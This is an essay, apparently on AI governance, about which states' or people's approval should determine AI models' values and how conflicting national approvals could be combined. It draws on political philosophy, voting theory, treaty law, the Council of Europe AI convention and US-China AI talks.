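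Suppose a bookseller in Toronto asks an AI agent to buy an old travel memoir from a dealer in Berlin, translate it into English and Turkish, and sell the translations on her website. The German author published it in 1955 and died in 1965. One chapter insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and insulting him is a crime there.

| Step | Law a court would probably apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
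| Buying the book | German contract law, unless the dealer's terms choose another | Lawful |
| Translating it in Toronto | Canadian copyright law | Lawful, because the author's copyright in Canada ended in 2015 |
| Selling to readers in Canada | Canadian law | Lawful |
| Selling to readers in Turkey | Turkish copyright and criminal law | Needs the heirs' permission until the end of 2035, and the chapter on Atatürk may be a crime |

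Each candidate rule gets part of this case wrong. If the agent follows the user's law, it will sell the book in Turkey. If it follows the law where its developer or its servers are based, and both are in the United States, it may refuse even the translation, because American copyright in a book from 1955 can last until the end of 2050. If it follows the law where the people affected live, and the heirs live in Germany, it will apply German copyright, which also runs until 2035. If it follows the strictest law it can find, it will deny Canadians a book that Canadian law lets them read.

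Going step by step works better. The agent can buy the book, translate it and sell it in Canada, while blocking sales to Turkey and other countries where the copyright still runs. This solution, from the Australian case, requires the agent to know where the readers are and to recognize that the task raises four legal questions. Kolt and colleagues want developers to test whether systems can identify the applicable law, which a good score on American legal questions would not show.

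For uncertain cases, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, leaving out illegitimate influences such as the chance of bribing a judge. They compare this with American federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law it has not yet settled. The method works within the United States because legal rules determine which state's court to predict. In the bookseller's case, a Canadian judge would not punish her under Turkish criminal law, but a Turkish judge might. The agent would need to choose a court before making a prediction, and their article does not settle how it should choose between countries.

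They do see a related danger within one country, where a single judge could change the law for every agent at once. They propose that randomly chosen panels of judges from across the United States hear these disputes. No one could convene such a panel for Canada and Turkey. If developers had trained agents to obey every court order the agents found, the Canadian order against Google would have become a worldwide rule for them without giving any American court a chance to object.

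Agents could also simply ask the user. The bookseller may know that she has no Turkish customers. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop proceedings that agents would be much less useful if they had to consult a lawyer over every legal question, and most users could not answer one about Turkish copyright.

Automatic obedience would also extend governments' power beyond what they can enforce. The workshop's participants discussed what would happen if software applied the EU's privacy law to the whole internet without exception, so that rules officials rarely enforce suddenly took full effect. The change would be larger across borders. Today, Turkey can do little about a Toronto bookshop with no staff, money or customers there. If the shop's agent treated every law with a plausible claim as binding, it would delete the chapter on Atatürk for Canadian readers too, without Turkey having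 to enforce its law.

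## Whose approval ought to prevail

When two states' approvals conflict, the developer usually obeys the state that can hurt it more. This explains the outcome but doesn't justify it. At least five answers to the moral question have some merit. The approval that counts might come from each state for its own territory, from the state where the developer builds the model, from everyone the model affects, from individuals directly rather than through a state, or from any government that respects a minimum of human rights.

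Four invented cases help to tell the answers apart.

- **The dictator.** He approves a value specification under which chatbots must praise him and refuse questions about his political prisoners.
- **The referendum.** In a free vote, 70 percent of a country approves a rule that chatbots must call a minority foreigners and must not reply in its language.
- **The dissident.** She has fled to Toronto and asks a model for a leaflet against her former government. The model refuses because it follows that government's rules.
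- **The island.** A state of 10,000 people refuses its approval because the model tells users that a country stops being a state once the sea covers its land. (Tuvalu's constitution has declared the opposite since 2023.) No developer notices.

### Each state within its territory

Most governments take something like this argument for granted.

1. A people has the right to make its own rules.
2. When a government approves a model, it acts for its people.
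3. What a chatbot tells users in a country is mainly that country's business.
4. So a state's approval should prevail for users in its territory, and nowhere else.

The dictator is a problem for premise 2, that a government acts for its people. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) asked whether the consent of states can give bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) a right to rule. A body has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and people have a reason to follow them, or at least not to interfere with them, whatever they think of each one. Club members have such a reason when they have agreed to the club's rules. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that state consent cannot create a right to rule, because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, and a government that lacks legitimacy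 cannot pass it on to another body.

The argument is about international bodies, but it seems to apply within countries too. If a dictator has no right to make rules for his people, his approval gives a developer a practical reason to comply but not a moral one.

The philosopher John Rawls offers a way to repair the premise without requiring democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that liberal societies should tolerate non-liberal societies that are "decent", both by leaving them alone and by accepting them as equal members of international society. A decent society has no aggressive aims. Its law protects basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery, personal property, some liberty of conscience and similar treatment of similar cases. Its officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves everyone's good. It also consults its people through groups that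 represent them, and officials must give a real answer when a group dissents.

Rawls imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but other religions flourish without fear. He thought liberal countries should respect it, partly because contempt breeds resentment and partly because a society that others respect is more likely to reform itself.

On this view, Kazanistan could require chatbots to speak of Islam with reverence, a rule that would be hard to defend in a liberal state. It presumably could not require them to stay silent about its officials' crimes, since citizens can't object to crimes they have no way to learn about. So the repaired premise covers decent governments as well as democratic ones, but not the dictator.

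Audard explains that critics attack Rawls's compromise from opposite sides. Some think his criteria for toleration are too relaxed and excuse too many limits on human rights. Others complain that he exports liberalism, which matters more for the last of the five answers. A narrower problem is that Rawls was writing about the foreign policy of liberal states. A government could be right not to impose sanctions on Kazanistan over its chatbot rule, and a developer could still decline to build a product that follows the rule.

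The best defence of Premise 3, that chatbots are each country's own business, comes from *Proximity Principle, Adieu* by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who rejects the premise. People who lived near one another used to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than they dealt with strangers. It was therefore efficient for them to share standing rules, much as it is efficient for a firm to hire staff instead of negotiating every task separately. Goodin argues that distance is now a poor guide to who affects whom, and that nothing else about territory matters morally.

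Premise 3 still mostly holds for a chatbot's answers, because a developer can vary them by country. It fails for training data, which all countries share. The territorial answer therefore gives every state a right over training data that none can use without governing the others.

### The state where the developer builds the model

The problem of shared training suggests giving one state the last word.

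1. A model gets most of its values in training, and one state usually has authority over the company that trains it.
2. Only that state can inspect the training and order changes to it.
3. One set of weights needs one final decision.
4. A state that is able to supervise something may decide about it on behalf of everyone who uses it.
5. So the approval of the builder's state should prevail everywhere.

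Premise 4 infers the right to exercise authority from the ability to do so. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the same mistake applied to duties, in which an institution is assigned a duty merely because it has the resources to carry it out.

Being a democracy gives the builder's state little authority over people in other countries, just as a fair Danish vote would carry no authority in Beijing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democratic government answers to its own people. The US Congress would not answer to the Nigerians who talk to the model every day.

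A defender can reply that nobody forces the model on Nigerians, so by using it they accept its terms. Buchanan and Keohane doubt a similar reply about the WTO, because a weak state that stays out of the organization is at such a disadvantage that its decision to join is hardly voluntary. The same may be true of the strongest AI models if a country's universities and companies cannot compete without them. The reply would be stronger if many countries built good models, or if good ones were always free to download and alter.

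Premises 1 and 2 do support a more modest conclusion. If only one state can check how a company trains a model and how well it guards the weights, that state has a strong reason to do so, and other states have a reason to rely on its findings. But being able to inspect the training run does not qualify a state to decide what the model should say about Kashmir.

### Everyone the model affects

Applied to AI models, Goodin's argument would start with the people the models affect. He made the argument in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and restated it in a shorter paper four years later.

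1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. The people who count are all those whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect.
3. Almost any decision about a widely used model could affect almost anyone.
4. Every person's vote should count equally.
5. So everyone in the world should have an equal vote on the model's values.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends premise 1 by considering what follows if we reject it. If each community may take its own membership as given, then a country where one person in a thousand can vote is no less democratic than one where every adult can. Anyone who thinks women and workers had a democratic claim to the vote must reject this view.

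A narrower rule than Premise 2 would be circular, even though Premise 2 looks too broad. Suppose a developer wants the people affected to decide how a model describes the 1971 war in which Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan. Hardly anyone is affected if the vote leaves the account unchanged, but many Bangladeshis and Pakistanis are affected if the vote rewrites it. The developer would therefore need to know the result before deciding who should vote.

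*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that on this reading the principle can't determine where one democratic unit ends and the next begins, which is what people wanted it to do. The paper also questions premise 4. If people's right to take part comes from their interests, it's far from obvious that people with very different interests should have equal rights.

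In a worldwide vote on how a model should draw the border in Kashmir, about 1.4 billion Indians would face about 250 million Pakistanis, and the roughly 20 million people who live in the disputed region would have little influence on the result. Goodin is not worried about including everyone else, because people with no stake in a question will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. If the other six and a half billion people did vote at random, they would typically shift the margin by only about 80,000 votes. But many would vote for the country they like better or the religion they share, and Goodin accepts that non-random votes from people without a stake are a cause for concern.

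Goodin's later chapter has a better defence of equal votes. An assembly that handles many subjects can give everyone one vote, since a person with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another. He adds that this doesn't work for a body with a single task, such as a water board, where some people have more at stake in everything it does. A world assembly for AI models would be rather like a water board, because people whose language has little text online would have more at stake in most of its decisions than English speakers, who have plenty of alternatives. By Goodin's test, Premise 4 is therefore weak for such an assembly unless it also handled many other subjects.

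There is also no prospect of a world vote. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the world has no common public debate or agreed framework for one, and that a federation of existing states would inherit the defects of its undemocratic members. Goodin grants that his ideal may be politically impossible, and that pursuing it may even be undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

Part of his argument can be applied now. In the later chapter, he proposes that local bodies decide everything they can handle well, and that a wider electorate decide only matters that cross borders. For AI models, this would leave filters and system prompts to each country and treat training data as a common concern.

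### Individuals, without states

If governments misrepresent people and world elections are out of reach, perhaps developers should go to people directly.

1. Only people's own interests and judgments matter in the end, and a government counts only as their representative.
2. Developers can now consult people without going through governments.
3. They can combine the approvals of individuals into one set of values, or let each user choose.
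4. So the approval of individuals should prevail over that of any government.

Anthropic's public consultation and the Swiss survey for Apertus give premise 2 some support, though neither was binding.

Letting each user choose works well for matters that concern nobody else, such as how bluntly the model argues about religion. It works badly when the choice harms other people, as when a user approves of the model writing lies about a neighbour who has not agreed to it. User choice also doesn't settle what training data to use, because all users share it.

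In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed an ambitious way of combining everyone's approval. A superhuman AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up closer together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky treats humanity as a single group, not divided into states or factions. One of his aims was to remove any motive for people to fight over who writes the AI's goals.

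The problem is premise 3, that individual approvals can be combined. Nobody knows whether better-informed Chinese and Taiwanese citizens would agree about Taiwan's status. If they would not, the method gives no guidance to a chatbot that still has to answer a user's question about it. The method also stretches the word "approval", because no one has approved anything. No one can therefore withdraw their approval, and a person who protests can always be told that a wiser version of herself would consent.

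A defender might answer that we already let guardians act for people who can't speak for themselves, based on what is good for them. Goodin discusses guardians for future generations, who cannot vote today. He argues that a guardian must know a person's interests and be willing to act on them, and that people who are close, such as parents, usually meet both conditions. Knowledge and concern fade quickly with distance.

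An AI might know more about distant people than any human guardian could, but approving its values was supposed to settle whether it would be willing to serve them.

### Any approval that respects human rights

The last answer keeps the states and limits what they can ask for.

1. There are some human rights that no government may violate.
2. A developer must respect those rights whatever a government demands.
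3. Above that floor, reasonable societies differ, and each may decide for itself.
4. So a state's approval should prevail in its territory if it respects the floor, and otherwise it should not.

This is the territorial answer with a condition attached, and it has the most institutional support. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, set a standard of conduct for every company wherever it operates, even where the local government does not meet its own obligations. The standard isn't law, and each country still determines legal liability.

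Under Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights. When requirements conflict, they should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance everywhere.

This requires effort, but not always disobedience. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, says a company facing a conflict between national law and human rights can look for another way to comply, challenge the law in court, delay, practise "responsible non-compliance" or leave the country. A developer ordered to omit the 1989 protests could tell users that the reply leaves something out, contest the order or interpret it as narrowly as is plausible. The UN text on business relationships suggests that before leaving, a developer should consider whether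 its departure would itself harm people's rights. If it left, users in China might have only models that omit the protests without a notice.

The outcome depends on which human rights set the minimum standard. Buchanan and Keohane require international bodies to respect only the least controversial rights, and they name physical security, freedom from slavery and forced occupations, and subsistence. Most value requirements for chatbots, including China's, would meet that standard. The Guiding Principles set a higher one because they start from the International Bill of Human Rights, which includes the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information "regardless of frontiers". It allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security or public order, but a ban on mentioning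 a massacre would be hard to justify on those grounds.

The main objection is to premise 1, because the floor may reflect the values of only some states. Audard describes critics who see Rawls's scheme as liberalism presented as if it suited the whole world, and who doubt that non-Western cultures can accept it. Some of the history supports these critics. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 with 48 votes in favor and eight abstentions, while much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

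A defender of the floor could cite later agreement in reply, but can't rely on it heavily. According to Shift's *About This Interactive Version*, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles unanimously when its members included China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. But if an illegitimate government's consent cannot make a rule legitimate, it cannot make a human right universal either.

A better reply justifies the rights without appealing to any state. For Buchanan and Keohane, human rights protect interests that all people have against the threats they commonly face. Rawls thought that a society that regularly violates its people's basic rights runs on force, not cooperation, and that one can see this without holding any particular religion or philosophy. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, took a related approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*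 (2020). He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with very different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral theory. Human rights are one of his candidates, since people can support them for reasons drawn from Confucian, Islamic, African or Western thought.

These replies work best for a low floor. Hardly any tradition defends torture, so a ban on models that help torturers is difficult to dismiss as Western. Free expression is more contested, and it is the right that value requirements for chatbots most often restrict. A floor that protects a user who asks about Tiananmen Square is therefore probably not one that almost everyone would accept.

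### The four cases compared

| Whose approval | Dictator | Referendum | Dissident in Toronto | Island of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state at home | Prevails at home, unless Rawls's conditions apply | Prevails at home, with the same exception | Canada's rules apply | Its refusal holds at home |
| The builder's state | Prevails everywhere if he rules that state, and nowhere if he doesn't | Same | Refused if her old country built the model | Its refusal counts for nothing |
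| Everyone affected | One vote among billions | Subject to a world vote, within limits | Depends on the world vote | 10,000 votes among billions |
| Individuals | Counts as one person | Binds nobody who disagrees | She decides | Each islander decides |
| States above a rights floor | Depends on the height of the floor | Fails a high floor, may pass a low one | Canada's rules, plus her right to information if the floor is high | Its refusal holds at home, and developers should have asked |

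None of the five answers lets a government control what the dissident reads merely because she used to be its citizen. That is about the only point on which they all agree, and it does not guarantee her the leaflet. The territorial answer removes her old government's veto, but Canadian law only permits the leaflet and does not oblige anyone to write it, so the developer can still refuse. Possibly nobody approved that refusal, as with the flyers in the Oversight Board's test. Only the individual answer, in the version where users choose, clearly gets her the leaflet.

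In the dictator's case the builder-state answer stands out, because it gives him no say until his country trains a leading model and then lets him speak for the world. The floor is less decisive than one might expect. A duty to praise him violates nothing on Buchanan and Keohane's short list. Silence about his prisoners helps to hide violations that are on the list, but a developer that keeps silent is not obviously contributing to the imprisonment, as it would be if it handed over the names of users who asked about them.

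The referendum is harder because the procedure was fair. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a majority that persecutes a minority does not gain immunity by voting to do so. Goodin derives a similar limit from democratic theory itself, because the reasons for counting people's votes are also reasons not to let a majority vote for genocide or torture. Calling people foreigners and shutting out their language is much less severe than those examples. Article 27 of the Covenant is more specific, since it protects linguistic minorities' right to use their own language. So a high floor settles this case most clearly, and a world vote might get it wrong if the minority is also unpopular abroad.

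The island does badly under almost every approach. Its territorial right is real but has little effect if the developer never hears of the refusal, and its citizens would be about one in 800,000 voters in a world vote. Only the Guiding Principles, among the sources here, put the burden on the company, which should look for the people its product may harm and consult them, however small the group.

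A veto would protect the island better, but it is hard to design one that the dictator couldn't also use. For this reason, Buchanan and Keohane refuse to require every state's consent. They add that weak states are a majority in international bodies, and have more to fear from what powerful states do outside those bodies. Rawls expects a decent government to give its own dissenters a right to object and to receive a reasoned reply. Giving governments a similar right would help the island a good deal but the dictator very little.

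## Ways to combine approvals from several states

Even if everyone agreed on which states deserve a say, someone would still have to combine their answers into a text that a developer can use. Suppose a developer sends a 50-clause value specification to 20 states. Twelve accept it, five want amendments and three refuse. At least five procedures could handle these responses.

| Procedure | Rule | What a refusal does | How to exploit it |
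|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 20 must accept | Stops the text for everyone | Hold out for a favour |
| Majority vote | Enough votes bind all 20 | Nothing, if the others have the votes | Control the order of voting, or buy votes |
| Territorial control | Each state decides for its own users | Applies in that state only | Claim authority over users abroad |
| Core and annexes | All accept a short core, and each adds its own rules | Moves the clause out of the core, or keeps the state out | Reserve so much that the core means little |
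| Mutual recognition | Each accepts the others' approvals | Has to come with a good reason | Seek approval from the most lenient state |

### Unanimity

Under unanimity, no state has to accept a text it rejected. But the rule gives the most power to states that care least whether the talks succeed. In 1975, 35 states had almost finished the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security and human rights between the Western and Soviet blocs. They needed consensus, and Malta, with about 300,000 people, withheld its agreement until the others added a passage on reducing armed forces in the Mediterranean.

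Suppose a common text would save each of the 20 states €100 million a year in testing. Once 19 have accepted, the last one can in principle demand almost €1.9 billion a year from the others, because they would still be slightly better off than with no text. This gives every state a reason to go last.

Diplomats often win a holdout's agreement with vague wording that each government can read in its own way. This works poorly for a model because a developer has to decide during training which answers about 1989 to reward, whereas a treaty on "respect for history" can go uninterpreted for years. Whoever grades the answers would then make the real decision, as happened when a Chinese model graded Apertus on the Swiss Charter.

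### Majorities and weights

If 12 votes out of 20 were enough, the draft would pass without changes. The result then depends on how the votes are weighted.

- With one vote per state, as in the UN General Assembly, the 97 smallest members have a majority of the 193 votes and less than 5 percent of the world's people.
- With votes by population, the seven largest countries have just over half.
- With votes by money, rich countries dominate. In the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend mostly on financial contributions, the United States has about 16.5 percent. The most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone.

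The EU combines two of these methods. Most of its laws need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

A state's voting weight can also differ from its actual influence. In the European Economic Community of 1958, the three large members had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because they all had an even number of votes.

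Outvoting a state is easier than making it comply. In 2015 EU governments voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the members, against the votes of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic. Hungary took none of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired. A world vote on chatbots would be harder to enforce, because there would be no court to rule on violations and no money to withhold from states, as there is in the EU.

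### Three drafts and no winner

A majority may also have no consistent preference. Suppose the invented federation, republic and kingdom vote on three drafts of a rule for what a model should do when users ask about crimes by a past government. The model can *answer* from the evidence, *attribute* by reporting each government's position without judging it, or *decline* to discuss the subject.

| State | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Reason for the order |
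|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | Answer | Attribute | Decline | More information is better |
| Republic | Attribute | Decline | Answer | It wants its official account heard, and fears the evidence |
| Kingdom | Decline | Answer | Attribute | It would rather have silence, but prefers evidence to its neighbours' propaganda |

The federation and the kingdom prefer *answer* to *attribute*. The federation and the republic prefer *attribute* to *decline*. The republic and the kingdom prefer *decline* to *answer*. Every draft loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

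If the states vote on two drafts and then put the winner against the third, the draft that enters last wins as long as every state votes honestly. A chair from the federation would therefore hold *answer* back until the second vote. A state can also change the result by voting against its favourite. If the first vote is between *answer* and *attribute*, honest voting ends with *decline*, the federation's last choice. If the federation votes for *attribute* in the first round instead, *attribute* wins.

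Changing the states' voting weights doesn't end the circle unless one state gets a majority, such as 51 of 100 votes, and can decide everything alone. With 49, 48 and 3 votes, any two states still outvote the third.

If three states ranked three drafts at random, a circle would appear about once in 18 times. No circle can appear if every state sees the drafts as points on one line, say from strict to permissive, and always prefers the nearer of two points on the same side of its favourite. The middle state's favourite then beats every other draft. This condition might hold in a dispute about how much violence a model may depict. It fits disputes about history less well, because governments care about whose version the model tells as well as how much it tells.

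### Giving each state its own sphere

To avoid the trouble with voting on a common text, each state could decide for its own users. The economist Amartya Sen showed in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) that this approach can lead to contradictions. He considered rules for ranking outcomes that work whatever people want, rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it, and give at least two people the final say over some private matter each. Sen proved that any such rule will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle. His example was two people with strong views about which of them should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

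The same thing can happen with states. Suppose the question is who can get a chatbot to give a frank account of a massacre in the republic.

- The republic would like nobody to get it. If someone must, it prefers its own users, whom its police can watch, to users in the federation, who might call for sanctions.
- The federation most wants the republic's users to get it, because its own users can read about the massacre in any newspaper. It still prefers that its own users get it rather than nobody.

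Under territorial control, the republic blocks the account and the federation allows it, so only the federation's users get it. But both governments would prefer that only the republic's users got it. Allowing the account everywhere doesn't solve this, because the republic ranks that outcome last.

So territorial control does not avoid Sen's result on its own. It would if no state cared what foreigners read, but the kingdom's worldwide ban on satire shows that this is unrealistic. It would also avoid the result if the procedure ignored what states want for users abroad. The philosopher Robert Nozick took roughly this view in 1974, treating rights as limits on what a collective may decide rather than as part of its ranking.

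Ignoring those wishes seems right in this case, because the outcome both governments prefer would require the federation to hide a massacre from its own people and the republic to keep a promise it had strong reasons to break. The training data, which all the states share, is still the more serious limit.

### A common core with national annexes

States could agree on a short set of core rules for every version of the model and put the rest into national annexes. The core might rule out help with biological weapons and require a notice when the model leaves something out for legal reasons. Each annex could cover elections, religion and history. OpenAI's limits on persecution and mass surveillance already work as a core of this kind, although the company wrote them privately and no state has ratified them.

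The core shrinks as more states join. If each state has a 95 percent chance of accepting any given clause, independently of the others, ten states will all accept about 30 of the 50 clauses, 20 states about 18, and 60 states about two.

States have long had to combine their approvals when making treaties. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a state may join with a reservation, which excludes or changes certain terms for itself. Before the Second World War, every other party usually had to accept the reservation. After the Soviet Union and its allies made reservations to the Genocide Convention, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state could be a party if others objected to its reservation. In 1951 the Court answered, by seven votes to five, that it could if the reservation was compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". The 1969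 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties made this the general rule, unless the treaty itself forbids the reservation.

Reservations can settle disputes about speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred. The United States joined in 1992 with a reservation that it would not restrict speech protected by its constitution, and it might well have stayed out without that option.

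The weakness of allowing reservations is that each state largely judges for itself whether another's reservation fits the treaty's purpose. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 but accepted no duty that contradicts "the norms of Islamic law". Several European governments objected that this made it unclear what Saudi Arabia had agreed to, but Saudi Arabia remained a party.

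Reservations cause a problem in an agreement about a model that they don't cause in ordinary treaties. Under the Vienna rules, a reservation changes the treaty between the reserving state and each state that accepts it, while an objection can remove the disputed clause between the reserving and objecting states. Twenty states form 190 pairs, and each pair could have slightly different obligations. Lawyers can manage that, but a developer needs a single set of instructions for each country's version of the model. The agreement would have to provide that the annex of the user's country applies and that no reservation affects users in other countries.

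The drafters would also have to word the statement of purpose carefully. A reservation by the republic against the notice about omissions would be compatible with a stated purpose of preventing mass deaths, but it would defeat a stated purpose of ensuring that users know when a state has limited an answer.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The nearest real example of a core is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Article 1, in the text published by the Council of the EU, aims to make AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", but it does not specify how a chatbot should answer any question.

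By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United States, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

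The convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states adjust their duties to the way they divide power internally. No signatory had used it by October. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take other appropriate measures, and three signatories had already declared their choice. Norway will apply the principles, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. Under the draft decision reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention "exclusively through" that act and other EU law, so it could ratify without changing much in its own rules.

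Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", which is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing somewhat improves a government's reputation, while ratification brings parliamentary votes and a conference of the parties that would monitor the government. Signing still has a legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify. But if a text this general has one ratification after two years, a specific treaty on chatbots' answers would probably do worse.

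### Mutual recognition

States can also skip the common text and accept each other's approvals. The EU does this for many goods because of a 1979 Court of Justice ruling on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent alcohol, and Cassis de Dijon had 15 to 20 percent, so an importer could not sell it in Germany. The Court ruled that Germany had to admit a drink that was lawfully on sale in France unless it had a good reason, such as public health, to keep it out. Germany argued, among other things, that weak drinks get people used to alcohol. The Court was not persuaded, and thought a label showing the strength would protect buyers well enough.

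Aircraft regulators rely on each other in a similar way. The country where a plane is designed certifies it, and others usually check that work only in part. This reliance broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017, and the European regulator accepted it the same month. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software using data from a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

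| Authority | Grounded the plane | Cleared it again |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

The European regulator did its own review this time and added conditions. It let pilots switch off a distracting false stall warning and temporarily banned the use of autopilot for certain precision landings. For more than a year, the repaired plane was approved to fly in the United States but not in China, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Trade tensions with the United States may have contributed to that delay.

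The case is a problem for supporters of recognition. In 2017 European regulators relied largely on the FAA, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, so their approval added little. Recognition of AI tests would have the same weakness, since developers do much of the testing in both China and the United States.

Still, all three authorities wanted planes that don't crash. They disagreed about evidence, so more evidence could bring them to agree. This is the main reason recognition is easier for safety tests than for political values. If American testers find that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, German officials learn something they want to know. If Chinese officials find that a model upholds core socialist values, the Germans gain no reason to approve it and perhaps a reason not to, and more testing wouldn't change that.

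Recognition can still cover some disagreements about values. Under EU broadcasting law, a television channel mainly follows the rules of the member state it broadcasts from. Sweden banned advertising aimed at children under 12, but the Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that it could not apply this ban to channels broadcasting from other EU countries. Swedes accepted, or at least put up with, Britain's rules for advertising that Swedish children saw. That disagreement was fairly small, and EU states share a court and a list of basic rights, whereas China and Germany share neither and have a larger disagreement about 1989.

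The Swedish case also shows how companies can exploit recognition, since a channel could avoid the ban by broadcasting from Britain. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing such "regulatory venue shopping" among the reasons for making countries' AI rules overlap. A chatbot developer could do the same by seeking approval from whichever state had the least demanding review.

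Under a more modest agreement, states would recognize each other's measurements but not each other's verdicts. One laboratory could report how often a model refuses questions about Taiwan, and each government could draw its own conclusion. This would save some repeated testing if the governments trusted the laboratory.

### The US-China talks

Of the large AI powers, the United States and China have the most different value requirements. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and the two governments began a new dialogue in autumn 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on September 24 that the first round had just taken place. At a summit in Washington that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They met again in Shenzhen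 on November 19.

Before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that he had also named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few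 results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or how they would apply.

None of these accounts covers what a chatbot may say about politics, history or religion. Keeping humans in command of weapons is a value, and Xi also spoke of keeping AI under human control, but this concerns who gives the orders, not how a model describes Taiwan. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said even that would require both countries to first make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

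The exchange on testing comes closest to mutual recognition. If it went well, each government might one day accept the other's finding that a model can't carry out a cyberattack alone. A developer would still need separate answers about Taiwan for each country. The two governments also disagree about who should set common rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".
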